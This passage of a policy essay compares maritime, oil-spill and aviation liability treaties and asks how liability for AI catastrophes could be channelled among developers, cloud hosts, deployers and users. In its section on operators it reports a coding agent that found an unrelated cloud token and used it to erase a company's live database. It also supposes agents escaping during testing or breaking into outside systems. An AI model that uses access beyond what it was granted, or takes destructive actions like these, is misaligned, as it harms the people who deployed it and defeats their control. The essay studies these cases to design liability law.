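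The companies had good reason to doubt that the limit would hold. Under the 1851 Act, an owner loses the limit if the negligence was within its own "privity or knowledge". Federal prosecutors have charged Synergy with knowingly relying on an improper fuel pump and lying to investigators, which Synergy denies. Lawyers for Baltimore argue that a conviction would remove the limit, according to The Maritime Executive (2026), but the criminal trial is set for October 2027.

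Insurance seems to have determined the size of the settlement. Maryland examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that $2.25 billion was the most it could get from them, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Shipowners mostly insure through mutuals called P&I clubs, twelve of which cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share large losses. Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim* reports that these twelve clubs put the insured loss at $2.8 billion or more, twice their previous record.

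The clubs had provided cover of more than sixty times the limit that the Dali's owner claimed, which counts against the argument that insurers need a low legal cap before they will cover a large risk. The clubs could do so because thousands of ships pay into the system and each policy has its own ceiling. The few frontier AI developers have no comparable pool.

A different rule blocked more of the remaining claims than the cap did. In *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), the Supreme Court held that people generally cannot recover in negligence for purely financial losses caused by damage to someone else's property. On 25 August 2026, Bredar applied this rule to dismiss most of the unsettled claims, including those of a sugar refiner, a yacht dealer and dockworkers who had lost work (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*). Baltimore's claim for a damaged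 water main and four claims for damaged cargo survived (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

Many of the worm's victims would be in the dockworkers' position, so an AI liability law would have to state whether it covers purely financial losses. Otherwise, even a generous cap might be worth nothing to these victims.

The law on ship collisions does not channel claims to the owner, so more than two years after the accident, the Dali's owner and manager were still arguing with its builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, over how to divide a bill that channelling would have sent to one company. American investigators traced the ship's blackout to a loose wire and found Hyundai partly at fault. Maryland plans to sue Hyundai. The owner and manager have already sued, but a judge in Pennsylvania ruled in August 2026 that the case belonged elsewhere,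 according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. They have appealed.

### The system for oil spills

Oil tankers got their own liability rules after the Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, which spread to British and French beaches. The owner argued in an American court that its liability was limited to $50, the value of the one lifeboat that had survived. Governments responded with a liability convention in 1969 and a second treaty in 1971 that created a compensation fund. Revised versions from 1992 now apply, and IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains their text.

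The tanker's registered owner is strictly liable, except in a few cases such as war, an exceptional natural disaster or sabotage by someone else. The cap on the owner's liability depends on the ship's tonnage. For a tanker of up to 5,000 tons it is 4.51 million SDR, and each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR.

Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to its cap. Member states must enforce this for every such tanker using their ports, wherever its owner registered it. Shipowners therefore cannot avoid the duty by registering in a country outside the treaty, unless they also stop trading with members. A group of countries with large markets could similarly require insurance from any developer that sold a frontier model to their businesses, even if the developer's own country had no such law.

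Victims can sue the insurer directly. An owner that was personally reckless loses its cap on liability, but its insurer keeps the cap. Under the same rule, shareholders of a reckless AI developer could face unlimited liability while its insurer still knew the most it would have to pay.

If the owner's layer doesn't cover the claims, the 1992 Fund pays more. Its money comes from oil receivers, which are refineries and other companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. More than 420 receivers contribute, and over 130 of them also finance an optional third layer, according to the IOPC Funds (2023). The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate in *IOPC Funds*, a guide from REMPEC, the Mediterranean's marine pollution centre.

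| Layer | Who pays | Most that victims can receive in total |
|---|---|---|
| Liability convention | Shipowner or its insurer | 89.77 million SDR ($126 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers | 203 million SDR ($286 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in states that join | 750 million SDR ($1.06 billion) |

These ceilings have risen a long way. The 1969 convention's maximum was about 14 million SDR. The 1992 version raised it to 59.7 million, and the fund brought the total available to 135 million. The IMO's Legal Committee raised both ceilings by half ten months after the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999. In May 2003, six months after the Prestige sank off Spain, governments agreed to create the Supplementary Fund.

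Victims of those spills did not benefit, because the higher ceilings applied only to spills from November 2003 onwards. The Prestige's victims had 135 million SDR to share, about €172 million. Spain's Supreme Court later put the damages at more than €1.5 billion, according to *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (Insurance Journal, 2018). Because the fund held so little, claimants had a strong reason to sue someone else.

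### Suing someone other than the shipowner

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz lost its steering and ran aground in Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tonnes of crude. Its registered owner was a Liberian subsidiary of Standard Oil of Indiana, the American oil company known as Amoco, and the 1969 convention capped the owner's liability at about $17 million. The French government and Breton towns got round the cap by suing in Chicago, where the parent company had its headquarters. In 1984 the judge found that the parent and another subsidiary had been negligent, partly in maintaining the ship and training the crew. The case lasted until 1992, and the claimants received about $200 million, including interest.

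Two gaps in the 1969 convention made this possible. It barred claims against the owner's employees and agents but did not mention the owner's parent company, and the United States had never joined, so an American court had no duty to apply it. The 1992 version partly closed the first gap by also protecting the crew, pilots, salvors, charterers, managers and operators. A parent company is still exposed unless it fits one of those descriptions.

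All these people lose their protection if they personally cause the damage recklessly, knowing that it will probably happen. French claimants used this exception after the Erika spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil along 400 kilometres of coast. The oil company Total had inspected and approved the ship before it carried Total's oil. The Paris appeal court decided that Total had only been negligent in doing so, so channelling protected it from civil claims. In September 2012 France's highest court annulled that part of the judgment because it considered Total reckless, according to a summary in the CML CMI Database.

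That court accepted that Total, as the charterer in practice, came within the channelling rule. It even applied the rule to RINA, the classification society that had certified the ship as fit to sail, but found that RINA too had been reckless (IOPC Funds). The judgment was worth about €200 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2012). Part of it was for harm to nature itself, whereas the convention covers only lost profits and reasonable work to restore the environment.

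Two French courts disagreed about whether the same inspection was careless or reckless. A cloud host or deployer that relied on a similar exception in an AI law would face the same uncertainty. If it had tested the developer's model before using it, victims could cite the test results as proof that it knew of the danger. Total might have been less exposed to liability if it had never inspected the ship, and a liability law should not discourage inspections.

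Spain tried two other targets after the Prestige spill. One was the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had approved the 26-year-old tanker. Spain sued it in New York, outside the treaty, as French claimants had sued Amoco in Chicago. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court rejected it in 2012 because Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. Suing outside the treaty system avoided the channelling rule, but Spain still had to prove fault.

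Claimants also pursued the ship's insurer, a P&I club in London. Under the convention, the insurer owed only the owner's limit, then about 19 million SDR. But the owner also had an ordinary liability policy for up to $1 billion. The Spanish courts based civil liability on the captain's criminal conviction and held the insurer liable under that policy. Its share came to about €855 million.

But the policy required arbitration in London. It also had a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the insurer owed nothing until the owner had paid the victims from its own money (HFW). The European Union's highest court sided with Spain in 2022 (Gangcuangco, 2023, *Court rules in favour of London P&I Club in oil spill case*), but English courts have refused to enforce the Spanish judgment. In June 2026 the insurer was asking the UK Supreme Court to make Spain compensate it for bringing the suit in Spain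 (Dourou, 2026, *Insurers Say Spain Owes Damages Over €855M Oil Spill Case*).

The convention fixed what the insurer owed under one policy but did not stop a national court from using another. To protect AI insurers, a legislature would have to make the cap apply to every policy they had sold that covered the same accident. It should also forbid "pay to be paid" clauses, which would defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance if the developer went bankrupt.

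These cases do not show that channelling always fails, since the oil funds had dealt with nearly 160 spills by 2025. Channelling came under most pressure where losses greatly exceeded the money available and a rich company was closely connected to the accident. An AI catastrophe would probably have both features, since many frontier developers work with richer cloud companies and investors.

### The American alternative

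The United States stayed outside the oil treaties, partly because Congress thought their limits too low and did not want them to override state law. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It made the party responsible for a ship or well strictly liable up to a cap, and provided a public fund financed by a tax on oil. But it let each state impose further liability, capped or uncapped. It also removed the federal cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules.

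For an offshore well, the responsible company had to pay all the clean-up costs and up to $75 million in damages. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within two months BP promised $20 billion for claims. In October it told the court that it would not rely on the $75 million cap, although it denied gross negligence. Four years later the judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied anyway. BP eventually put its total costs at about $65 billion.

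The rig's owner, Transocean, tried to use the 1851 Act to limit its liability to about $27 million. It eventually paid $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims’ Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

BP's decision suggests that a low cap may matter little to a rich company that is under political pressure and likely to lose the cap in court. A small driller with the same well might have relied on the cap or gone bankrupt. After the spill, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the cap for offshore wells, but the Senate did not agree. In 2014 officials raised it to about $134 million, which only made up for inflation since 1990.

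### Why the oil treaties lasted

The international system has survived worse shortfalls than the ones that destroyed the airline cap, partly because it has layers. When the Erika and Prestige spills showed that there was too little money, governments could add to the total without making shipowners insure all of it. The third layer, the Supplementary Fund, is optional. Countries that want more compensation can join, and only their own oil receivers pay for it. The Warsaw Convention offered no such choice, so the United States could get more for its passengers only by threatening to leave.

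The procedure for raising the limits is also simple. A quarter of the member states can propose an increase, and two-thirds of those voting in the Legal Committee can adopt it. It takes effect three years later unless a quarter of the members object within the first eighteen months. States that do nothing are bound, so no increase has to wait for approval from the US Senate or any other national legislature. To protect shipowners, the treaty bars the limits from rising by more than 6% a year, counted from 1993, or to more than three times their 1992 level. Without a new treaty, the cap for a tanker therefore cannot exceed about 179 million SDR.

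But a simple procedure for raising limits works only if states use it. The limits on the first two layers of compensation have not changed since 2003, while American prices have risen by about three-quarters. Shipowners' caps for tankers have therefore lost more than two-fifths of their real value in dollars. The Montreal Convention's scheduled reviews of airlines' limits are safer because nobody has to request them.

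The second payer may be the most useful part to copy. Oil companies choose which tankers to hire and gain from cheap transport, so they can reasonably be asked to share the cost of spills. The fund collects from hundreds of oil receivers, so it can raise a large sum without ruining any of them, and it still exists if the shipowner goes bankrupt. For AI, the closest match would be large businesses that use frontier models. A levy on their spending on those models would draw on far more companies than a pool of five developers would, and if the levy varied with risk, the businesses would have some reason to prefer safer suppliers.

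Like the American tax on oil, the levy on oil receivers does not vary with risk. The system has also never had to raise money on the scale of an AI catastrophe. By 2025, after almost half a century, the funds had paid about $1 billion in total. That is less than the Supplementary Fund's ceiling for a single spill and about a third of one per cent of the worm's damage.

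## Why some liability treaties never took effect

The oil treaties worked well enough that governments copied them for other dangerous cargoes. In May 1996, governments adopted a convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS). It covers more than 2,000 substances, including acids, fertilisers and liquefied natural gas, and applies to deaths from fires and explosions as well as to pollution. According to IMO (2026), the convention will enter into force on 29 November 2027, more than 31 years after its adoption.

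### The hazardous cargo convention

As in the oil treaties, the ship's registered owner is strictly liable up to a cap and must insure for that amount. The cap is 10 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 tons. Each further ton adds 1,500 SDR up to 50,000 tons and 360 SDR after that, to a maximum of 100 million SDR. These amounts are 15% higher if packaged goods contributed to the damage. A fund covers damage above the owner's cap, bringing the total available to 250 million SDR, or about $360 million. Companies that receive these cargoes in bulk pay for the fund.

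For a chemical tanker of 20,000 tons, the owner's cap would be:

10 million + (18,000 × 1,500) = 37 million SDR

If the tanker exploded in port and did 300 million SDR of damage, the owner's insurer would pay 37 million, the fund would pay 213 million, and the victims would bear the other 50 million.

The fund will collect money only after an accident, in proportion to how much cargo each company received. Every member state therefore has to report its companies' cargoes each year, and this requirement was a major reason the treaty stalled. IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) gives three reasons for the delay. States would have had to count a vast range of packaged goods as well as bulk cargo. For liquefied natural gas, the levy fell on the cargo's owner, who might be in a country where the fund could not collect. And states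 that did ratify failed to submit their reports.

In 2010 governments rewrote the convention to exempt packaged goods from the reports and the levy, and raised the shipowner's liability cap for those goods instead. The receiver of liquefied gas pays the levy unless the titleholder has agreed to pay it. A state must submit a cargo report to join. If it later stops reporting, its victims can claim only for death and injury until it submits the missing reports.

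States were slow to join after these changes. Norway joined in April 2017, seven years after the rewrite. To take effect, the treaty needed 12 states whose companies together received 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo a year. After Slovakia joined in November 2023, it had eight states and 17.5 million tonnes, according to the HNS Convention website. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified in April 2026, and the treaty met its conditions for taking effect on 29 May. Finland has since become the thirteenth member. The members include Norway and nine EU states, and the law firm HFW expects in *The 2010 HNS Convention and LNG* that the treaty's reach will be limited at first.

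The levy probably gave states a reason to wait for one another. If the fund had to raise 213 million SDR for the tanker, companies receiving 40 million tonnes would pay about $8 a tonne. If they received only 17.5 million tonnes, they would pay almost $18 a tonne. The 40-million-tonne condition protects early members from the higher charge, but also means a small country gains nothing by joining until larger ones do.

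### Six other treaties

The HNS convention at least met its conditions for taking effect. The table shows the status of six other liability treaties, according to the official lists kept by the United Nations and its aviation agency, ICAO.

| Treaty | Adopted | Members needed | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Convention, on damage by aircraft to people on the ground | 1952 | In force since 1958 | 51 |
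| Guatemala City Protocol, with an unbreakable limit for air passengers | 1971 | 30 | 8 |
| Convention on dangerous goods carried by road, rail and inland waterway | 1989 | 5 | 1 |
| Basel Protocol, on hazardous waste | 1999 | 20 | 12 |
| General Risks Convention, on aircraft accidents that harm people on the ground | 2009 | 35 | 12 |
| Unlawful Interference Convention, on hijackings and other attacks | 2009 | 35, with 750 million passengers a year | 10 |

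Delegates adopted the Guatemala City Protocol by 36 votes to 6. The United States, Britain and France signed it but never ratified it (ICAO's list, French text, *Protocole portant modification de la Convention pour l'unification de certaines règles*). Peru was the latest country to ratify it, in 2021, more than two decades after most airlines had given up limits on their liability to passengers.

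Liberia, which joined in 2005, is the only member of the 1989 convention on dangerous goods, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage Caused during Carriage of Dangerous Goods*. Experts who met to revive the treaty reported that governments mainly thought its caps too high. UNECE's *Report of the Ad Hoc Meeting of Experts on Its Second Session* (2002) records proposals to cut the total from 30 million SDR to 12 million for road carriers, from 30 million to 20 million for railways, and from 15 million to 7 million for river vessels. Members of the road hauliers' association also unanimously rejected channelling liability to the carrier. The Rhine shipping commission, which was drafting a similar treaty, had noticed that the caps in its draft would defeat the aim of compensating victims of a catastrophe.

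Under the Basel Protocol, the exporting side is generally liable for damage from hazardous waste until the disposal company takes possession of it, and the disposal company is liable from then on. Ten European countries signed the protocol, but none has ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*. Seven of its twelve members are in Africa.

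### People under the flight path

The Rome Convention protects strangers on the ground, so it is the closest of these precedents to the worm. The aims stated in its preamble are to compensate them adequately and to limit liability so that it doesn't hinder international aviation. An airline is strictly liable, up to a cap, when its aircraft is registered in one member state and does damage in another.

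Most of the leading aviation countries stayed out of the convention or left it. The United States did not sign, according to ICAO's *Status of the United States with Regard to International Air Law Instruments*. Britain, France, the Netherlands and India signed but never ratified, according to ICAO's *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*. Canada left in 1976, Australia in 2000 and Nigeria in 2002. Of the countries that later formed the G8, only Italy and Russia are members.

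*A Study on the Modernization of the Rome Convention and its Issues* (Kim and Maeng, 2008) identifies the cap as a main reason. Suppose a foreign airliner crashes into a street in a country whose courts award full damages. The residents' claims against the airline are capped only if that country has joined the treaty. Joining would also limit the liability of the country's own airlines when they crashed abroad, but a government would find it hard to defend that exchange to the people living near its airports. The treaty is a better bargain for a country where victims would otherwise have to prove negligence against an uninsured foreign company, which may be why so many of the 51 members are poorer countries.

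Raising the limits did not help much. According to Mondaq's *The Rome Convention Re-Visited*, a 1978 protocol allowed up to 125,000 SDR (about $180,000 at the current exchange rate) for each person killed or injured. LegaCarta's *Protocol to Amend the Convention on Damage by Foreign Aircraft* lists about a dozen ratifications. By 1988 American families received an average of more than $500,000 after domestic crashes, so if a country with similar awards had ratified the protocol, its residents would still have had to give up most of their damages.

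The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived interest in liability for damage on the ground, because the losses there were far larger than insurers were used to. Negotiations then stalled over who should pay for terrorism. Petras (2007), in *An Alternative Proposal to Modernize the Liability Regime for Surface Damage*, suggested a separate treaty for terrorism, modelled on the 1972 convention that makes states liable for damage by their space objects. In *Modernization of the Rome Convention of 1952*, a paper for ICAO's assembly, the airlines' trade body IATA instead stressed the importance of an unbreakable cap on liability for terrorist attacks.

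In 2009 governments adopted two aviation treaties on damage to third parties, one for ordinary accidents and one for attacks. The second would cap the airline's liability and set up an international fund, financed by charges on air travel. Because the fund depends on those charges, the treaty needs members with a combined 750 million departing passengers a year, in addition to 35 ratifications, to take effect. Nine of its ten members have declared passenger numbers totalling about 13 million, less than 2% of the requirement, according to ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*. No G8 country has signed either treaty.

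ICAO may have stopped expecting the two 2009 treaties to take effect. Its *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) lists the treaties that its assembly urges countries to ratify. The list includes the Montreal Convention on passengers but neither of the 2009 treaties.

### Sachs's three explanations

In *Beyond the Liability Wall* (2008), the law professor Noah Sachs counted more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force. He blamed conflicts of interest between rich and poor countries, high negotiating costs for small expected gains, and terms too demanding for states to accept.

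The Basel Protocol fits the first explanation best. Poorer countries worried about imported waste had reason to join, while the richer countries that might export it had reason to stay out. Rich and poor countries also split over the Rome Convention, but there the rich countries stayed out largely because the treaty would have given their residents too little. Differences in wealth explain very little about the 1989 convention on dangerous goods or the HNS convention, which stalled among European countries with broadly similar interests.

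Governments showed little interest in a liability treaty for dangerous goods, largely because they expected to gain little from it. Only five countries sent representatives to the 2002 meeting. The largest reported claim for river transport was 125,000 SDR, which gave governments little reason to change their laws. By contrast, the Torrey Canyon oil spill showed how much a treaty might be worth, and governments agreed on a convention within three years. The September 11 attacks showed this too, but the treaty that followed has only ten members. A disaster can prompt governments to negotiate, but their legislatures may already have provided for the victims by the time a treaty is ready to ratify.

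The third explanation covers most of the cases, partly because "onerous" is such a broad term. For the HNS convention it meant paperwork, though the seven-year wait for Norway suggests there were other problems too. Hauliers objected to being the only target for claims. Carriers and their insurers wanted lower caps for dangerous goods, whereas rich countries rejected the Rome Convention because its caps were too low. An AI treaty could easily face both objections to its caps at once.

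The Montreal Convention avoided most of these difficulties. It leaves the size of damages to national law, so countries with generous courts gave up little by joining. It needs no international fund, and most airlines had already accepted its main terms. Its 140 members are good evidence that states will ratify a liability treaty that requires this little of them, but much weaker evidence that they would ratify one with a shared fund and a cap on total liability for each accident.

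### An AI convention

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, but the worm alone did damage in forty countries. As with the Basel Protocol, the countries with the most to gain from a treaty would be those with victims but no developers. They could bring a treaty into force among themselves, but the companies that ought to pay would be in countries that hadn't joined. If the treaty instead required both the United States and China to join before it took effect, either could block it.

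Tran thinks rivalry between the two would make agreement difficult. Each wants to keep its advantage and has reason to distrust what the other discloses, and both might prefer to let foreigners bear some of the risk. The nuclear treaties had similar trouble, although much less was at stake commercially. The Paris and Vienna systems, neither of which included China, operated independently until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member state of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member state of the other.

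The United States and China do share one interest, which is making court judgments enforceable across borders. An American harmed by an American model can already sue at home, but would have little chance of collecting from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States. Chinese victims of American models have the same problem with developers that have no assets in China. A treaty could make each country's courts enforce the other's judgments, but both would gain only if each believed that the other would honour a very large judgment against one of its most important companies.

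An AI treaty would probably need less paperwork than the HNS convention, because officials would track a handful of developers instead of every company that imports chemicals. But the information would be more sensitive. A government willing to report how much acid its ports received may not want to report how much computing power went into its newest model. The HNS convention also defines its scope by lists of substances, and no comparable list exists for AI. Tran expects disputes over which events would qualify as AI incidents and how much cover each type should have.

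The HNS convention's ceiling of $360 million would also pay for only about a tenth of one per cent of the worm's damage. Covering a third of it would require a ceiling of $100 billion, nearly 280 times as high. Tran points out that if a treaty required as much insurance as the Paris Convention does, countries with little capital or weak insurance markets might be unable to take part.

Tran's paper describes a more promising model, the compensation scheme for COVID-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme. People with serious side effects could claim without proving fault, even in countries where courts barely functioned. Manufacturers wanted the scheme because lawsuits in dozens of countries could have slowed supply, and poorer countries wanted the vaccines. AI developers might accept a similar scheme in exchange for protection from suits abroad. Tran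 doubts that taxpayers should finance one, because AI companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses. That objection would not apply if the developers paid.

Tran also suggests that a sudden catastrophe might briefly make governments willing to cooperate, as financial crises have. That is possible, but the aftermath of September 11 is a reason not to count on it. Such cooperation would also come too late for the first victims, as the higher limits on liability for oil pollution did.

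### Acting without a treaty

Sachs argued that liability could also grow stronger outside treaties, as norms against harming other countries spread. For AI, the obvious starting point is the law of the countries where developers are based. Developers' assets are there, so a victim with a local judgment would not have to persuade a foreign court to enforce it. French claimants took this approach when they sued Amoco in Chicago.

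But American courts do not always agree to hear such cases. They dismissed the Fukushima claims against General Electric, in one case because Japan was already compensating people. A statute could remove doubt about whether courts would hear these claims by giving foreigners harmed by American developers' AI the same claims as Americans, backed by the same insurance.

A cap would make Congress less willing to do this. Suppose liability for the worm were capped at $100 billion, and $100 billion of the $300 billion in losses were American. Americans would recover all their losses if only they could claim, but just a third if all the victims shared the money in proportion to their losses. Members of Congress answer to American voters, so they would have a reason to exclude foreign claims.

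But if the statute shut foreigners out, they would sue in their own countries, where judges would not have to respect an American cap. A developer could lose its European customers and data centres to those judgments, and its insurer would no longer know the most it might have to pay. To get the certainty that Trout wants from a cap, a country needs either a treaty or foreign courts that choose to respect the cap.

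Unlimited liability depends less on other countries than capped liability does. It has no cap for a foreign court to ignore, and foreign claims reduce what American victims receive only if the developer runs out of money. Weil's proposal could therefore be largely effective under American law alone, at least for American companies. The punitive damages he proposes might still be hard to collect abroad, but these companies' main assets are in the United States.

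A country that wanted a cap could open its compensation fund to residents of any country whose courts agreed to enforce the cap. Residents of other countries would have no access to the fund but could sue as they liked. In the General Electric case, an American court deferred to Japan's scheme without a treaty, but one ruling is weak support for a worldwide policy, and Japan's scheme did not cap payouts.

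National law also has limited reach over foreign developers. An American statute would do little about a Chinese company with no assets in the United States, and Congress may hesitate to burden American developers while their Chinese rivals face no similar law. If China passed its own law, the two statutes together would cover most frontier developers without the two governments having to negotiate.

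A treaty could come later. The Price-Anderson Act preceded the Paris Convention by three years, and airlines waived their passenger limits three years before governments adopted the Montreal Convention. AI developers that already had to carry insurance at home would have reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rules, as the American airlines did.

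## Whether AI has an operator to whom liability can be channelled

A law that channels liability has to name the party that pays. For a nuclear accident, that is the reactor's licensee, and for an oil spill, it is the ship's registered owner. Victims can look up either one in a public record, and each is in charge of the reactor or ship from day to day. Several companies usually share control of an AI system, and no register lists them.

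An accident in April 2026 involved four companies, each of which could probably have prevented it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used it to erase the storage volume that held the live database. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, PocketOS had given the agent access to its files, and the cloud provider's system had accepted the token.

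Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that American courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI model goes rogue, even though the Trump administration is relying on liability to keep AI safe.

### Developer, cloud host, deployer and user

The developer is the strongest candidate for the operator. Only the developer can retrain the model, and some safeguards work better inside the model than in each product built on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data. Frontier developers are also few enough for an insurer to inspect them all. But one company may train a model and another may develop it further. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act therefore holds every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, including a parent company that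 manages the work but excluding passive investors.

The cloud host looks most like a reactor licensee because it owns the building and the computers, and it can switch the computers off. However, it rents the computers to many customers and may not know what they are running. Making it liable would encourage it to monitor all its customers without making any model safer. A host that sells access to the model itself is a better candidate for liability, because it can monitor use and close accounts.

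The deployer resembles a shipowner, who decides where the ship goes and who sails it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an agent as the deployer's instrument, at least where the deployer can configure, restrict and shut it down. But according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, and there may be several in one chain. Few deployers could pay for a catastrophe, and no insurer could inspect them all.

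The user gives an AI agent instructions but may see little of what it then does. In an example from *Acting with AI* (2026), a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, and the agent compares airlines, enters the payment details and buys the ticket without checking back with the user.

A register could at least make some of these parties easier to find. A bill described by Senator Warner's office (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted AI agents. That would help a customer whose registered shopping agent overspent, but not the victims of the $300 billion worm, which escaped before its developer had released anything.

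The developer is the best single party to channel liability to for catastrophes, because it controls what the model can do and could realistically be inspected by an insurer. How well this works depends on the accident.

### Five accidents under a developer-only rule

Suppose a statute makes the developer alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for any catastrophe its model causes, and that each of the following accidents is large enough to count as a catastrophe.

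If a developer's own agent breaks into an outside system during testing, channelled liability would make the developer pay. Hardly anyone else could have prevented the accident, because the developer chose the test, the barriers around it and when to stop. The rule would also fill a gap in American law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. The article quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

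Suppose a bank lets an AI agent move money without a spending limit, and the agent's mistakes cause losses at other firms. If liability is channelled to the developer, the developer pays those firms and the bank owes them nothing, so the bank has less reason to be careful. If a $1 million system of limits would remove a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss, it is worth $20 million to society, but to the bank it is worth only the reduction in its own expected losses.

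The developer could charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them, but it would first have to find out how thousands of customers had set up their agents. A reactor owner has an easier task, because it can inspect a supplier's valve before installing it.

If liability is channelled to the developer, the developer pays when a criminal uses its hosted model in an attack. If the rule is truly exclusive, victims cannot sue the criminal, but they lose little because most criminals are hard to find and could not pay. The developer has a strong reason to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and close suspicious accounts. However, if a reseller provides access and only it can see who the customers are, it escapes liability and has less reason to check them.

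Kierans and colleagues support holding developers responsible for misuse. They point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if they failed to put adequate security in place. But if a developer's liability depended on whether its security was adequate, victims would have to prove fault, which strict liability would make unnecessary.

If someone alters a freely downloadable model and it causes harm, channelling makes the original developer pay and lets the person who altered it escape liability. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies once it has published the weights, so its only useful precautions are those it takes beforehand, such as testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards, or deciding not to publish. The rule therefore works mainly as a charge on open release. That is reasonable for a model that could help to cause a catastrophe, but a company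 that removes safeguards for profit should still be liable.

According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes its provider under the EU's AI Act and takes on a provider's duties. A liability law could likewise transfer responsibility to the deployer when the deployer's change caused the harm.

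If liability is channelled to the developer, the developer pays for the harm a thief does with stolen model weights, even though it is also a victim of the theft. This gives it a reason to spend heavily on security. But if the thief got in through a cloud host's weak defences, the host is not liable, so it takes less care.

Stolen copies do not expire, so the law also needs a time limit. The ARCH Act's five-year limit applies only when a developer "releases" its weights, so it would not cover theft. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore be liable for longer than one that released them. A better rule would start the time limit when the developer reported the theft, which would also encourage it to report quickly.

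### The same accidents under shared liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, is one of two American proposals that would let victims pursue more than one company. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or a dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Other deployers would have to stay in the case only if the developer were insolvent, beyond the court's reach or unable to pay.

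The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for states. If a defective frontier model causes harm, the bill would make any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause jointly and severally liable. Whoever pays could recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm.

| Accident | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
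|---|---|---|
| Escape during testing | Developer, but the claim is uncertain before release | Developer, if a court treats the unreleased model as a defective product |
| Bank's bad configuration | Developer, if its design or warnings were at fault; bank as a fallback | Developer and bank, if the model was defective |
| Criminal misuse of a hosted model | Criminal; developer too, if the misuse was foreseeable and the model defective | Developer, host and criminal, if the model was defective and each contributed |
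| Altered open model | Whoever altered it; developer too, unless the alteration was the sole cause | Developer, unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
| Stolen weights | Thief; developer too, if its own fault contributed | Thief; developer too, if weak security made the model defective |

Shared liability works better than channelling where someone other than the developer could have prevented the harm. If the bank's agent ran on a defective AI model but the bank was 80% responsible, the other firms could collect their whole $2 billion from the developer under the model bill. The developer could then recover $1.6 billion from the bank. Both would have reason to take care, but they would need separate lawyers and insurance, and experts would argue over the bank's 80% share.

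If the bank's settings were the only problem, neither bill would normally make the bank pay, because both mainly cover faults in the product. The other firms would have to sue the bank under ordinary negligence law, which both bills largely leave in place.

The AI LEAD Act's strict liability may not cover an accident during testing. It applies to defects that exist when the developer sells or distributes a product, and a model that escapes during testing may never have been sold or distributed. A developer-only rule that expressly covered training and testing would protect victims of such accidents better.

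Both bills also treat altered models according to what the original developer could have expected. The model bill does not excuse a developer for changes that it knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. People often remove safeguards from downloadable models, so developers would seldom be excused. An unwelcome side effect is that a developer that has studied tampering will find it harder to claim that it did not foresee a particular alteration.

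The AI LEAD Act comes close to channelling when the developer is solvent, because the court must dismiss an innocent deployer. But few developers could pay for a $300 billion catastrophe, so deployers would lose this protection when they most needed it. A hospital that had used the model exactly as intended might owe as much as the developer. It could seek repayment, but a bankrupt developer could repay little.

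### What counts as a critical AI occurrence

The special rules would apply only to some accidents, so the statute has to define which ones. Trout suggests several criteria, and the table applies three definitions to three very different events.

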